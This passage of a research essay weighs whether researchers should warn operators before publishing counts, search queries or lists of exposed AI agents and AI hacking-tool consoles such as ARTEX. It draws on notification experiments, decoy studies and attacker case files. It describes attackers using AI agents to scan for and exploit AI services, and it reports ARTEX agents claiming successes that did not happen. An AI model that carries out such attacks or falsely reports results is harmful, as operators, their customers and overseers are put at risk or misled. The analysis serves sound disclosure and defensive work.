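| Known WordPress flaws, 2016 | 25 | 15 |

The choice of experiment can change the estimate fivefold, while the lost agents reduce it by less than half. The estimate therefore depends less on the lost agents than on whether operators of AI agents behave like network professionals or like the owners of neglected websites.

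Notifying the operators of exposed agents would probably have less effect than the Heartbleed notices did, because fewer of the messages would reach the right person. The Heartbleed notices went mainly to people who run networks for a living and whose mailboxes are in the public records. A notice about a hobbyist's agent has to pass through a hosting provider that may not forward it. In the experiments, more messages failed because they never reached the right person than because someone read the full report and ignored it. Hobbyists who do receive a notice may be more likely to act on it, since they may not know that their agent is public, whereas the Heartbleed recipients already knew about the flaw. Turning on a login is also easier than patching dozens of servers.

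The 41.6% figure for vanishing agents may be too high. It comes from MCP servers, many of which are probably short-lived, whereas a personal assistant is most useful when it runs all the time. Among the MCP servers that Padilla rated critical, only 22% had disappeared after three days, and at that rate the Heartbleed estimate would be 99 extra repairs instead of 74. The Heartbleed researchers also took their list from a scan four days before they sent the notices, so their result already includes some losses from servers disappearing, and subtracting the full 41.6% counts part of those losses twice.

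Padilla's reports to the maintainers of MCP servers give some early evidence of how people who build AI services respond. Some acknowledged and fixed a flaw within 24 hours, while others stayed silent for weeks. *Exposed by Design* doesn't yet give response rates. Maintainers on GitHub are also easier to reach than operators behind an abuse mailbox. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) describes finding reliable contact details at scale as a new challenge for researchers.

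The estimate also assumes that every agent has a separate recipient, but one hosting provider may receive the notices for thousands of agents, as Baidu or Tencent would for the OpenClaw agents on GeoDataViewer's map. The operators of those agents hear nothing if the provider ignores the notices. If it agrees to write to its customers, they get a warning from a company they know, and the researcher needs only one good contact there.

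## Arguments for and against publishing without contacting operators

Notifying operators usually raises the share who repair their systems by 2 to 13 percentage points. People who think operators deserve a warning can point to the dozens of extra repairs per thousand operators, while those who think contact is a waste of time can point out that most operators still do nothing. These rates can't settle whether a researcher may publish without contacting anyone, because that also depends on how publication affects the operators who weren't contacted.

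### The case for publishing without contact

Researchers who publish without contacting operators rarely set out their reasons in full, but a defence of the practice would run roughly as follows:

1. Contacting operators is impracticable when there are thousands of them.
2. A public warning reaches them anyway.
3. Anyone can already search for the same systems, so publication adds little danger.
4. Contact brings legal risk, and recipients take it for fraud.

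The difficulty and legal risk of contacting operators are reasons not to contact them. But a researcher who can't warn operators can still choose not to reveal how to find them, so these reasons support publication only if a public warning is about as effective as contact, or if publication does little harm.

The number of operators to contact is often smaller than the headline count of exposed agents. Censys counted 21,639 OpenClaw agents on 31 January 2026, but most required a token, and a University of Hong Kong alert put the number without a login at more than 900. Emailing that many operators by hand would be slow, but a script could do it easily. Finding out which agents have no login takes some extra probing, and the resulting list may be out of date within days, judging by the churn among MCP servers in *Exposed by Design*. That makes slow, individual letters nearly pointless, but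 it isn't an objection to sending an automatic notice the same day.

A public warning reaches some operators, including people whose agents no scan can find. But an operator who doesn't know that their agent is public has no reason to think that an article about exposed agents applies to them. The best evidence is the Heartbleed experiment, in which direct notices still increased patching after three weeks of heavy publicity, probably because they listed each recipient's own vulnerable machines, which a news article can't do. The supposed halving of exposed OpenClaw agents in early 2026 doesn't weaken this argument, because the two totals came from different methods.

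The fear of legal trouble is better founded, since earlier warnings have led to a threatened lawsuit and a visit from armed police. Publishing also carries some legal risk, because any operator's lawyer can learn from the article who did the scanning. It probably feels safer because no particular operator learns from it that the researcher looked at their machine. A researcher who worries about this can give the list to a response team or a non-profit instead of writing to operators. In Belgium and Portugal, staying silent is the riskier choice for anyone whose tests would otherwise be an offence.

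Most of the weight therefore falls on the claim that attackers can find the same systems without help.

### What attackers find on their own

Attackers do search for AI services. The most detailed account comes from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, which obtained one attacker's files after the attacker's own AI agent put them on the public internet by mistake. The attacker, based in Zhuhai, China, sent instructions over Telegram to Hermes Agent, an open-source agent running a DeepSeek model.

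On 7 May 2026 the agent searched for servers running Langflow, a tool for building AI workflows that had a critical flaw. It searched FOFA for pages with "Langflow" in the title, got a list of 84 servers, downloaded published attack code, and ran the code's scanner on the list. Only one server had a vulnerable version, and the break-in failed there because the flaw works only under certain settings, which that server didn't have. The agent wrote "Deployments small (84 alive), exploitable probably 0" and moved on.

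To find a better target, the agent looked up ten kinds of software on FOFA and compared how many copies of each were online. It chose n8n, for which FOFA listed 647,017 copies, nearly six times as many as Censys reported that July. It sampled about 100 of the 25,209 copies in China, managed to probe roughly 40, and found three running vulnerable versions. It failed again because the pages it needed to attack required a login. The same person had more success with manual attacks, which also started from FOFA searches. That person took data from three organisations through a flaw in Citrix network gateways and ran commands on 11 servers running Marimo, a program for writing and running Python code.

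A published fingerprint would have barely helped this agent. Its search term was the product's name, which anybody would try first, and it failed because of how the servers were set up, not because it had trouble finding them. The number of servers did affect its choice of targets. It gave up on Langflow partly because there were so few servers, and chose n8n partly because there seemed to be hundreds of thousands. The agent got those totals from FOFA and didn't need a researcher's report, but the episode is a reason to doubt that a bare count is useless to attackers.

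Unlike this case, which involves one attacker, decoys record many, though usually with less detail about how each attacker found them. The security company Zenity placed decoy model servers, gateways and agents with several cloud providers around the world. Its report *Proof Over Prediction* counts nearly 10,000 attack attempts. Almost 3,000 of them, from more than 20 addresses, tried to extract the keys held by LiteLLM gateways. After a different LiteLLM flaw was published on 10 April 2026, the first attempts to exploit it arrived within five days, and nearly 600 followed over six weeks from eight addresses. A companion article, Zenity Labs' *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, describes some attacks as coming within a day of a flaw's publication. Some intruders ran their own AI work on the decoys for free, and one used a decoy to direct an automated hacking agent at a French online shop.

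These results are a good reason to be careful about announcing a flaw before operators can repair it. They are much weaker evidence against announcing a fingerprint. One intruder accidentally revealed a home-made scanner for listing LiteLLM servers, so at least one attacker could find them without a published search query.

For *OllamaDrama*, researchers at the Technical University of Denmark built a decoy that imitates Ollama with no model behind it. A simple version gave fixed answers. A more elaborate one remembered what each visitor had done and could handle easy prompts, such as sums or requests to repeat a word. The researchers ran one of each on a rented cloud server in Frankfurt and one of each on a university network, and didn't advertise any of them. Between 29 June and 20 September 2026, the four decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses:

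| What the visitor did | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for the version or the list and details of models | 230,841 | 79.4% |
| Used a model | 56,063 | 19.3% |
| Tried to download, upload, create or delete a model | 3,983 | 1.4% |

Large numbers of strangers therefore found these servers without a report to guide them. Most only looked, and the totals probably include some traffic from research scanners. Those who used a model mostly sent trivial tests, such as multiplication questions. The smallest group accounts for much of the clearly hostile activity, including attempts to read password files and install cryptocurrency-mining software. All 3,832 download requests came from 45 addresses.

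*OllamaDrama* also gives weak evidence that some visitors may have picked the decoys from a service such as Shodan. Only 1,072 of the addresses requested the front page, which an ordinary scan would fetch first. But the researchers also suggest that attackers may use different addresses for different stages, or may go directly to the paths where Ollama answers.

Attackers also found OpenClaw early. *Caught in the Wild* (Fogel and Cohen, 2026) describes a decoy OpenClaw gateway that received its first probes within minutes. Many of the requests used the correct names of OpenClaw's internal commands. The article appeared on 29 January, two days before the date of Censys's count, so the attackers didn't need Censys's query. They may have been reacting to earlier news, though, since a researcher had found hundreds of open control panels on 25 January. The group was also small, with seven addresses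 sending all of the traffic that Fogel and Cohen break down and one of them sending 67% of it. By 31 March, according to an article on longform.social, 9,993 addresses were probing OpenClaw's default port in a single day, although the article notes that other software uses that port too.

All this supports the claim that attackers don't depend on researchers' reports, but search results may still help them. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a criminal marketplace that resold access to other people's AI services at a discount. Its operators tested each new server, on average, two to eight hours after it was publicly scanned. Cohen and Fogel conclude that the operators were either watching public scan results or running their own scans. Rankiteo's *ComfyUI, Langflow, Ollama, Gradio and Open WebUI*, a second-hand account of research by the Chinese security team XLab,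 describes a botnet that uses Shodan to find exposed AI services. Attackers presumably use search services like Shodan to save work, and a report that makes the searches easier or more complete saves them a little more.

The data is also searchable only because somebody collected it. *Revealing the Black Box of Device Search Engine* reports that all four scanning companies said they fetched only front pages and a few standard files, but the paper's evidence contradicted this. Even Censys, the most restrained of the four, had extracted people's email addresses and telephone numbers from exposed company directories. A newspaper that repeats a total can fairly say that the underlying records were already available, but a scanning company can't excuse its own publication as easily, because it made those records available.

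### The case for warning operators first

The opposing argument is shorter:

1. Publication raises the risk to systems that attackers can identify.
2. Anyone who creates a risk to others for their own benefit owes them a warning.
3. Cheap ways of warning many operators at once exist.

If all of this is true, a publisher should at least use the cheap channels before publishing.

The operator creates most of the risk by leaving the agent open, and defenders of publication will blame the operator for it, but a publisher can add to the danger. A journalist who reports that a popular lock is easy to pick doesn't have to write to everyone who owns one. Printing the addresses of houses with that lock on the front door is worse, and the owners' failure to buy a better lock is a poor excuse for it. A publisher's obligations depend on how much danger the publication adds and how directly it points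 to particular people. Some of those people made no mistake, such as customers whose details sit in a database behind someone else's agent. Under the Menlo principles, researchers should consider them too.

The publisher's benefit matters mostly because it can help cover the cost of notifying operators. A company that wins customers with a report can pay for an afternoon of sending notices. An academic also benefits from publishing a paper, but usually has less money and no staff to answer replies.

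Operators may deserve a warning even if publication adds no risk. Someone who sees a stranger's front door open and could easily tell them probably should, whether or not they mention the door to anyone else. By the same reasoning, a researcher who finds open agents and publishes nothing still has a reason to notify the operators. This duty is weaker than the duty of someone who adds to a danger, and it is more easily outweighed when sending the warning takes a lot of effort or is risky.

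Researchers have inexpensive ways to notify operators. Shadowserver's *Network Reporting* gives network owners free reports based on daily scans, which they can process automatically. DIVD CSIRT, the response team of the volunteer-run Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, scans for flaws worldwide and warns the people who can fix them, free of charge. Hosting providers could reach even more people at once. At least 30% of the OpenClaw agents in Censys's January count, or about 6,500, were on Alibaba Cloud, so researchers could report them all to one company. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* found that 98.6% of the agents ran on cloud or hosting networks, mainly those of DigitalOcean, Alibaba Cloud and Tencent.

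Reports that take little effort to send may still go unread. In the 2016 website experiment, five large hosting providers opened none of the reports. Sharing lists of vulnerable systems also creates a risk that someone will steal them. DIVD CSIRT records in its list of cases that attackers hacked the institute itself in 2026, in an attack involving AI agents. A stolen list would be more useful to an attacker than most published search queries, because the notifier has already checked which systems are vulnerable. A researcher can limit the damage by sending each recipient only the addresses it is responsible for and by deleting the full list afterwards.

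Neither problem is a good reason to skip the notice, which takes only an afternoon's work. Even the most pessimistic estimate from the earlier experiments is about 15 extra repairs for every 1,000 open agents, which is worth that effort.

### The harm that publication adds

The remaining premise, that publication raises the risk, is the hardest to assess. Most of the harm to open agents would happen without any report, and decoy studies such as *OllamaDrama* measure that background risk. The harm added by a report is the difference between the attack rate after it and what the rate would have been otherwise. Nobody seems to have measured this difference for AI services.

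The closest existing experiment is in *Cloud Watching* (2023), whose researchers wanted to know whether attackers use search engines for internet-connected devices. They put decoys on 33 addresses at Stanford University. Each decoy imitated a web server and two services for logging in to a machine remotely, SSH and the older, unencrypted Telnet. On eight of the addresses, which had been unused for at least four years, the researchers blocked Censys and Shodan completely. On 18 others they let one of the two search engines find one of the three services. The last seven also blocked both search engines, but both had listed a web page there in the past. The table shows how much malicious traffic each group received per hour as a multiple of what the eight unlisted addresses received:

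| Service | Listed on Censys | Listed on Shodan | Address listed in the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web server | 4.0 | 5.8 | 7.3 |
| SSH | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Telnet | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.8 |

(The paper's text gives the 7.3 for web servers that are currently listed, but its detailed results put it in the last column.) Each combination of search engine and service covered only three addresses, so the multiples are rough. The addresses in the last column had also been used to scan the internet, so some visitors may have been trying to find out who was scanning them. Still, malicious traffic was higher in every listed group and came in short bursts, as it would if attackers found a server through a search and then moved on.

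This experiment measures something slightly different from what matters for AI services, which is how much more traffic arrives after a researcher publishes a total, a query or a list. If the researcher takes a count from Censys, the agents are already listed there, so the listing has already had its effect. More traffic also doesn't necessarily mean more harm from break-ins. The first competent intruder can take everything from an agent that has no login, and ten more visitors after that may not make things much worse for its owner.

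A researcher could measure the added harm directly with decoys. They would set up perhaps 200 decoy agents, wait until the scanning services had listed them all, and record attacks for a month. To test the effect of publishing a list, they would publish one containing a random half of the decoys. The list could contain only decoys, so that no real operator would be at risk. To test the effect of publishing a query, they would give half the decoys a page title that the query matches and the other half an equally plausible title that it misses. If attacks then rose from 10 to 16 a week on the published half and from 10 to 12 on the other half, publication would have added four attacks a week, and the other two would have happened anyway.

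Testing the effect of publishing totals is harder, because a headline about OpenClaw applies to every OpenClaw agent at once. The researcher would have to compare OpenClaw decoys with decoys of similar software that the report doesn't mention, and repeat this over several reports.

Simply comparing attacks before and after a report could easily mislead, because reports tend to appear when software is spreading fast or has a new flaw, and both attract attackers anyway. A single visitor can also distort the figures. *Scanning for AI Models* (Bruneau, 2026) found that a network of volunteers' sensors began recording probes for names such as "openclaw" on 10 March 2026. Only one address appeared to be sending them, and it had been scanning Bruneau's own sensor for other things since January. In *OllamaDrama*, one address sent 63,690 requests to a single decoy, more than a fifth of everything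 the study recorded. A good test would count separate attackers instead of requests and leave out visitors who only look.

A report can prevent break-ins as well as cause them, so it matters how much it raises the risk. As an invented example, suppose 2,000 agents have no login and each has a 10% chance of a break-in this month, which makes 200 break-ins. If a report raises the chance to 12% and leads 5% of the operators to close their agents, the remaining 1,900 suffer 228 break-ins. To keep the total at 200, one operator in six would have to close their agents. That is a high share for an article to persuade, since direct notices have usually raised the share of operators who act by 13 percentage points or less. If the report raised the chance only to 10.1%, persuading 1% of the operators would be enough. The balance also improves over a longer period, because most closed agents will probably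 stay closed, attackers may lose interest, and a report can persuade a vendor to change a default.

### Totals, search queries and lists

How well the two arguments work depends on what the researcher publishes. A total on its own, such as the 175,000 Ollama hosts that SentinelLABS reported, doesn't identify any operator. The researcher doesn't need to argue that the data was already searchable, because the total doesn't help anyone find a host. Attackers may learn from it which software is worth their time, as Unit 42's attacker did from the FOFA counts, but they can get that information elsewhere in seconds. Very small totals are an exception, because "one exposed agent at a named hospital" identifies the operator. For ordinary totals, publication changes little, and the reason to contact operators is that they are in danger and notifying them takes little effort.

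Publishing a total with a working search query is harder to judge. The query lets readers check the total and see what it leaves out. Several of the highest OpenClaw totals can't be checked because their publishers gave no query. But publishing a query is more dangerous when attackers would have trouble working it out themselves. Anyone could guess that Langflow's page title contains "Langflow". Censys's query for OpenClaw was less obvious, because it used the two abandoned names that most copies still showed. Both names had been in the news, so a competent attacker would have thought of them, but a careless one might not have. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures*, an article about a specific flaw, went further by testing several kinds of fingerprint and reporting which ones worked.

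A query also stays useful longer than a list of addresses because it finds agents that people install after the report comes out. No notice sent before publication could have warned those people. But a query based on the page title returns both protected and unprotected agents, so attackers still have to check each one. The claim that contact is impractical looks weak here, since someone with a working query and an account with the scanning service can often export the matching addresses and pass them on the same day.

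The case for publishing without contact mostly fails when the results are a searchable list. The Watchboard marked which agents had no login or had leaked credentials. A search for a page title doesn't show this, so the argument that anyone could already get the same data is wrong. The Watchboard also recorded each agent's network. Sending the relevant records to whoever ran each network would have taken very little extra work, so it's hard to see why the public should have got them first.

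### Companies that sell exposure monitoring

Most of the evidence that attackers are searching for AI services comes from companies that sell protection against such attacks. Unit 42's report ends with a list of Palo Alto Networks products, one of which alerts customers to exposed Langflow and n8n servers. Zenity uses data from its decoys to write detection rules for its product. Cohen and Fogel work for Pillar Security, which offers to find its customers' exposed AI services. Wiz also sells security software, and its *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes sustained attacks with tools adapted to each AI service.

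These companies gain from reporting large numbers and from publishing first. A finding that attackers are already everywhere helps sell their products and makes their own publications look harmless. OffSeq's *Mirage field report* shows how much the choice of number matters. Over about a month in mid-2026, the company's decoys recorded 5,446,849 events that its system linked to known flaws, but only 3,572 of them, fewer than one in a thousand, delivered an actual attack. Pillar's 35,000 "attack sessions" and Zenity's 10,000 "attack attempts" may be stricter counts than OffSeq's larger number, but it would be unwise to treat them as counts of attempted break-ins without knowing what each company included.

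A commercial motive doesn't make a finding false. *OllamaDrama*, which has no product to sell, also recorded heavy scanning and a few serious attacks, and released its data. Unit 42's account is credible partly because it reports failures, where an advertisement would more naturally have begun with a successful break-in.

The motive matters more for what these companies owe operators. A company that sells exposure alerts already has a system for telling people about their exposed machines, but it alerts only its paying customers and publishes a blog post for everyone else. Customers have registered their addresses with the company, which solves the hardest part of notification, and the company can't do the same for strangers. But it has the data, staff and industry contacts to send a list to Shadowserver or a hosting provider. A company that counted exposed agents in order to advertise therefore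 has a weaker case than a graduate student for calling notification impracticable.

### Middle positions

Researchers can report exposed systems to a regulator or manufacturer instead of contacting every operator. In October 2024, Censys found nearly 400 web-based control panels for American water facilities, all running the same software. Forty let any visitor operate the equipment, and another 264 let any visitor watch it. According to Censys' *Turning Off the (Information) Flow*, the company didn't write to the utilities, because its earlier attempts to notify operators had made it doubt that they would respond well. On 8 October it gave the whole list to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and it also told the software's manufacturer.

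The manufacturer's first reply was polite but noncommittal, and it began helping its customers after the EPA contacted it. Within nine days 24% of the systems were secure, and by mid-November 58% of those that had been open were secure. By May 2025 the number of open panels had fallen from more than 300 to fewer than 20. There was no control group, so some of these repairs might have happened anyway, but the drop is large. In December, two months after the private handover, CISA (2024) and the EPA published general advice for the water sector without listing utilities. Censys published its account only after its May scan and did not name the product.

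The same company published its OpenClaw total and a query on the day of the count, and its article doesn't mention notifying operators. There are reasonable grounds for treating the two cases differently. Water companies, unlike hobbyists, have a regulator, and OpenClaw was spreading extremely fast that week. Waiting a month to publish would have kept the warning from people while they were installing the software.

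That argument supports publishing the total and the safety advice immediately, but not publishing the query on the same day. A researcher could send the matching addresses to Shadowserver and the main hosting providers, release the total, and hold back the query for about four weeks, which leaves time for the notices to arrive and for one reminder. During those weeks, the researcher could share the query on request with other researchers so they could check the total. If the query turned out to be easy to guess, holding it back would help little, but it would do no harm.

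If readers need to see where the systems are, the publisher can group the records by country or network and merge any group small enough to identify someone. This is safer than publishing IP addresses with the last number hidden, which barely slows an attacker down.

Vendors can protect people whom no notice would reach. Fogel and Cohen traced OpenClaw's security changes through the public history of its code. On 26 January 2026, the project made a login compulsory by default, removed the setting that allowed the gateway to run without one, and fixed a bug that treated visitors arriving through a reverse proxy as the machine's owner. A researcher named O'Reilly had reported that bug to the developers. One report to a vendor could therefore protect everyone who installed the software afterwards, and most of OpenClaw's users had not yet installed it that week.

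The changes didn't protect copies that people had already installed and didn't update. Some visitors to Fogel and Cohen's decoy asked to use an older version of OpenClaw's protocol, apparently hoping to find such copies. A week later, more than two-thirds of the agents in *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* still had the Clawdbot title, so many of them may have been running code from before the change. Their operators had missed both the new default and a week of news coverage, so a message about their own machine was probably the best remaining chance of reaching them.

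## When the operator is an attacker

Some exposed AI agents are attacking other people, and telling their operators that strangers can see the agents may only help the operators hide. The case for notifying operators assumes instead that they are the ones in danger. Researchers faced this problem in November 2026, when they found thousands of exposed consoles for AI hacking tools, most of them for a tool called ARTEX.

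### A testing tool that attackers adopted

ARTEX is open-source software for penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. A developer who goes by Autumn-27 and writes in Chinese released it in late July 2026. *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* (Cox, 2026) explains that the operator connects a language model of their choice to ARTEX, which then creates agents for different parts of the job, from studying the target to stealing its data. The operator directs the agents through a web console on their own server, and internet scans find that console.

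Attackers were using ARTEX within weeks. *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (Poireault, 2026) lists the main cases. In early October the security company CrowdStrike linked ARTEX to a campaign against South Korean financial institutions. Later that month Microsoft linked it to a Chinese state-aligned group that had broken into the systems of many customers of ConnectWise, which sells IT management software. The FBI issued a warning on 13 November. *FBI ARTEX Alert* (Todd) reports that in some intrusions the attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

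Autumn-27 removed the code from GitHub on 8 October and denied any part in the attacks. An English translation of the code appeared there the same day. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that the security company Intezer found 8,427 exposed consoles between June and late November, 7,596 of them new since the removal.

The growth had started before the takedown, which the article treats as having backfired. Fewer than ten new consoles a week appeared in August, so nearly 800 of the 831 must have appeared between the start of September and the takedown, at about 150 a week. CrowdStrike had also published its findings the day before the takedown. The news that ARTEX worked well enough to rob banks may have attracted more new users than the takedown did.

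### How many consoles, and how many operators

On 5 November, Censys reported finding 1,465 hosts with an exposed ARTEX console. About 650 of them were in two blocks of identically configured machines, leaving roughly 815 deployments that looked distinct. The 650 could belong to one operator, a company selling ready-made copies, or someone running decoys, but they are very unlikely to belong to 650 separate attackers. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026), published the same day, found 1,608 live consoles, which is close to Censys's full count of 1,465.

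Shadowserver found about 4,200 exposed copies of AI hacking tools on 23 November. ARTEX made up around 70% on most days, so roughly 2,900 of the copies were probably ARTEX. Intezer also reports about 4,200, but it counted only ARTEX, over a whole week. The two results are compatible because the median console stayed reachable for only eight days, so a weekly count should be well above a daily one.

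Shadowserver's total had risen by about 500 since the previous day. Most of the rise came from PentestCode, another of the 15 tools, whose count tripled to over 600. It seems more likely that one person or a training course set up a batch of machines than that 400 new hackers chose the same tool on the same day. A change in the scan could also explain the rise.

The number of consoles open to strangers is less certain. *Сотні хакерських ШІ інструментів Artex стали публічно доступними в інтернеті* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch story, reports that Censys found more than 800 deployments that anyone could reach without a password. That is almost exactly the number of distinct-looking deployments. Either none of them required a login, or "exposed" was taken to mean "unprotected", as in some headlines about OpenClaw. At least some of the data was readable, because 32 of the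 hosts had open file directories, and Check Point describes watching attacks "from inside their own operator consoles".

### Reasons not to write to the operator

An ordinary operator who receives a notice may turn on a login, which benefits everyone. An attacker might do the same or move to another server, and investigators would lose sight of the operation. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online*, CrowdStrike found the South Korean campaign partly because the attacker had left open directories containing prompts, session histories and ARTEX configuration files. If a researcher had emailed the attacker about those directories in September, CrowdStrike might have had much less evidence.

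Some evidence survives after a console closes, because scanning services keep the records they have already collected. Intezer made its count from such records. However, stored scans mostly contain front pages, which show that a console existed but usually not whom it attacked.

An attacker's interests also count for much less than an ordinary operator's. Someone using an agent to rob a bank has little reason to complain that a researcher didn't tell them the agent was public.

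The reasons for not telling the attacker are also reasons to tell other people quickly. A second criminal could read the stolen data on an open console, or use the console to start new attacks. In the South Korean case, Censys's records show that the directories were already open in mid-August, about seven weeks before CrowdStrike published. The campaign CrowdStrike described began in late September, and file names in the directories suggested that payment and gaming services were targets too. Anyone who had read those file names in August could have warned some of the likely targets before the campaign began.

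### Victims, hosting providers and police

Victims should hear first, because they can still limit the damage. Ofonagoro (2026), in *ARTEX AI Agents Steal Credentials and Signing Certificates*, reports that criminals used ARTEX to steal passwords, keys, and the certificates that software companies use to prove a program is theirs. A thief with such a certificate can make malware look like the company's own product, so delay also endangers the company's customers. A company that learns of the theft can replace its passwords and have the certificate revoked.

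Victims are also easier to find than the operators of exposed agents. An attacker's console usually lists its targets, and a target such as a bank has a security team that the researcher can look up and contact without relying on an abuse mailbox.

The researcher should word the notice to the company carefully, because the console may be wrong. Poireault reports that Check Point found ARTEX's agents still fail at some attacks and hallucinate successes. A log entry about a stolen customer database could describe a theft that never happened. The notice should state what the console showed and when, and let the company check its own records. Testing a stolen password would be a faster check, but the researcher would then be breaking into the company's systems too.

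The police or a national response team should get a copy of the evidence, because they may be able to identify victims whom the researcher can't. They may also ask the researcher to wait while they trace the attacker. Any delay has to be short, because an intrusion can succeed within three hours. Warning the victims will probably alert the attacker, since stolen passwords will stop working, but it is still worth doing because an arrest months later won't recover the data.

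A hosting provider can cut the attacker off, but if it deletes the machine, it also destroys the evidence. The researcher should therefore ask the provider to preserve a copy of the machine before suspending the account. For an ordinary exposed agent, the researcher would want the provider to forward the report to its customer, but here the researcher should ask it not to, because the customer is the attacker.

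Shadowserver can't make that distinction for each address in its daily reports, so a network's owner may pass a report on to an attacker renting a machine there. Sending the reports still makes sense, because the network's owner is often not the attacker and may not know the software is running. An attacker who follows security news also knows by now that Shadowserver is looking for ARTEX.

None of this lets a researcher take control of the console, even to stop an attack in progress. The server could belong to another victim, and the stop command could alter records that the police need. President Trump's August 2026 memorandum on action against foreign criminal groups covers only approved companies.

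Security companies already publish research based on attackers' records. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, analyses prompt logs that Cisco Talos collected from attackers' machines, and Unit 42's account of the Langflow attacker also came from the attacker's files. Defenders can learn a good deal from such work, but the records can contain victims' names and passwords, so the companies should tell the victims before publishing and leave those details out.

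### What a match shows about the operator

These reasons for silence apply only if the operator is an attacker, which a fingerprint can't show. Every copy of ARTEX, including the English translation and several renamed versions, comes with the same browser icon, so a scanner can't distinguish a licensed tester's console from a bank robber's or a student's. Silas Cutler, who wrote Censys's report, said that authorised testers run many of the consoles. Intezer says that many belong to researchers and red teams, which organisations employ to test them by attacking them. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the share.

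The tools' suppliers can't tell attackers from honest testers either. CyberStrikeAI, a similar tool, told its users to test only systems they owned or had permission to test. ThreatBook, the Chinese security company that bought it in September 2026, withdrew the open-source version two months later because attackers were using it, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). The withdrawal affected honest testers as well as attackers, and both could still get independent copies.

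Mistaking a tester for an attacker can do serious harm. A tester's console may list unrepaired flaws in every client's systems. If the console is open and the researcher keeps quiet to avoid tipping off a supposed criminal, the clients remain at risk because a real criminal may find the list. The opposite mistake, notifying an actual attacker, loses evidence.

Further evidence can help separate the two, though most of it is weaker than it looks:

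| Evidence | Number found | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Another tool that Censys classes as a threat on the same host | 155 of 1,465 ARTEX hosts | Testers use many of the same tools |
| Open directory, in some cases with malware or attack code | 32 ARTEX hosts | Testers keep such files too |
| Traffic to Shadowserver's decoys from an address running an AI hacking tool | More than 80 addresses in two weeks | Someone else used the console, or a tester made a mistake |
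| The target says it authorised no test | No published figure | The person asked didn't know about a secret test |

Censys's list of threats includes ScopeSentry, a scanner by ARTEX's developer. ARTEX works with the domains and addresses that ScopeSentry finds, so a tester who installed both as intended could be among the 155. CyberStrikeAI was running on 70 of the ARTEX hosts. Cutler suggests that operators are using several hacking tools side by side, but someone comparing the tools for an employer would do the same.

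Shadowserver's decoys provide better evidence. Between 9 and 23 November, they recorded more than 10,000 events from addresses that Shadowserver had identified as running AI hacking tools. No client had hired anyone to test those decoys, so an attack on one is hard to explain as authorised work. The true share of hostile operators could differ from the 2% (about 80 of 4,200) that this evidence suggests. An attacker who has picked out a particular bank has no reason to touch a decoy, and if a console has no login, someone other than its operator may have launched the attack.

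The most useful step is to ask the target whether it authorized a penetration test. Permission separates a test from a crime, and the target knows whether it gave any. If it hired a tester, it can tell them to close the console, and if it didn't, it learns of the attack from the question. The researcher should ask a senior member of the security team, since companies sometimes keep a test secret from other staff. The researcher doesn't have to decide first whether the operator is an attacker, because writing to the target is right in both cases.

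Often a researcher has only a matching icon and no list of targets. That isn't enough evidence to treat the operator as hostile, so the usual report to the network's owner or the national response team is appropriate. The report should name the software without accusing anyone of a crime. Shadowserver sensibly includes these tools in its ordinary report on the kinds of device on a network.

### Fingerprints of control servers

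Security companies were publishing fingerprints of attack infrastructure well before ARTEX. Most of these fingerprints identify command-and-control servers, which attackers use to direct machines they have broken into. Censys' *AdaptixC2* (2026) describes free command-and-control software that, by default, puts its own name in the headers of every error page. In June 2026 Censys found AdaptixC2 on 236 hosts, and published the search queries along with some of the hosts' addresses.

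Publishing without notice is easier to defend when the operator is an attacker than it is for OpenClaw. Published details that identify an attacker's server help protect possible victims from its operator, because a company can use them to block the server or search its own logs for past connections to it. A query for exposed OpenClaw assistants, by contrast, mainly helps people who want to find them.

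Publishing a fingerprint also shows attackers what to change. Some AdaptixC2 operators had already altered the headers but left the default text of the error page, and Censys published that text as a second fingerprint. Careful attackers will now change both, but the fingerprint will still catch careless ones, and Censys's results suggest there are many of them.

A list of ARTEX addresses goes out of date within days, and The Hacker News reports that the security company ReversingLabs found ARTEX's agents replacing blocked addresses within minutes. A published list is therefore more useful for searching old logs than for blocking new attacks. A provider may also give an abandoned address to another customer, who then has to explain why companies are blocking it.

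More seriously, some addresses belong to people who have done nothing wrong. Censys says that some of the AdaptixC2 hosts "are almost certainly authorized red team infrastructure", and that scanning can't establish what a server is for. It was reasonable for Censys to print one host's address, because the company had much better evidence than a fingerprint. The server was handing out malware from an open directory, including an installer that was disguised as a routine software update and set up twelve ways to stay on the victim's machine.

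Censys also published the addresses of other "notable" hosts on much weaker evidence. One used an unusual port. Another allowed remote desktop connections and had a certificate containing the name OpenClaw, which would fit a hobbyist or tester about as well as a criminal. Readers who wanted to investigate those servers could have found them with the published query, so leaving out the addresses would have hindered defenders very little.
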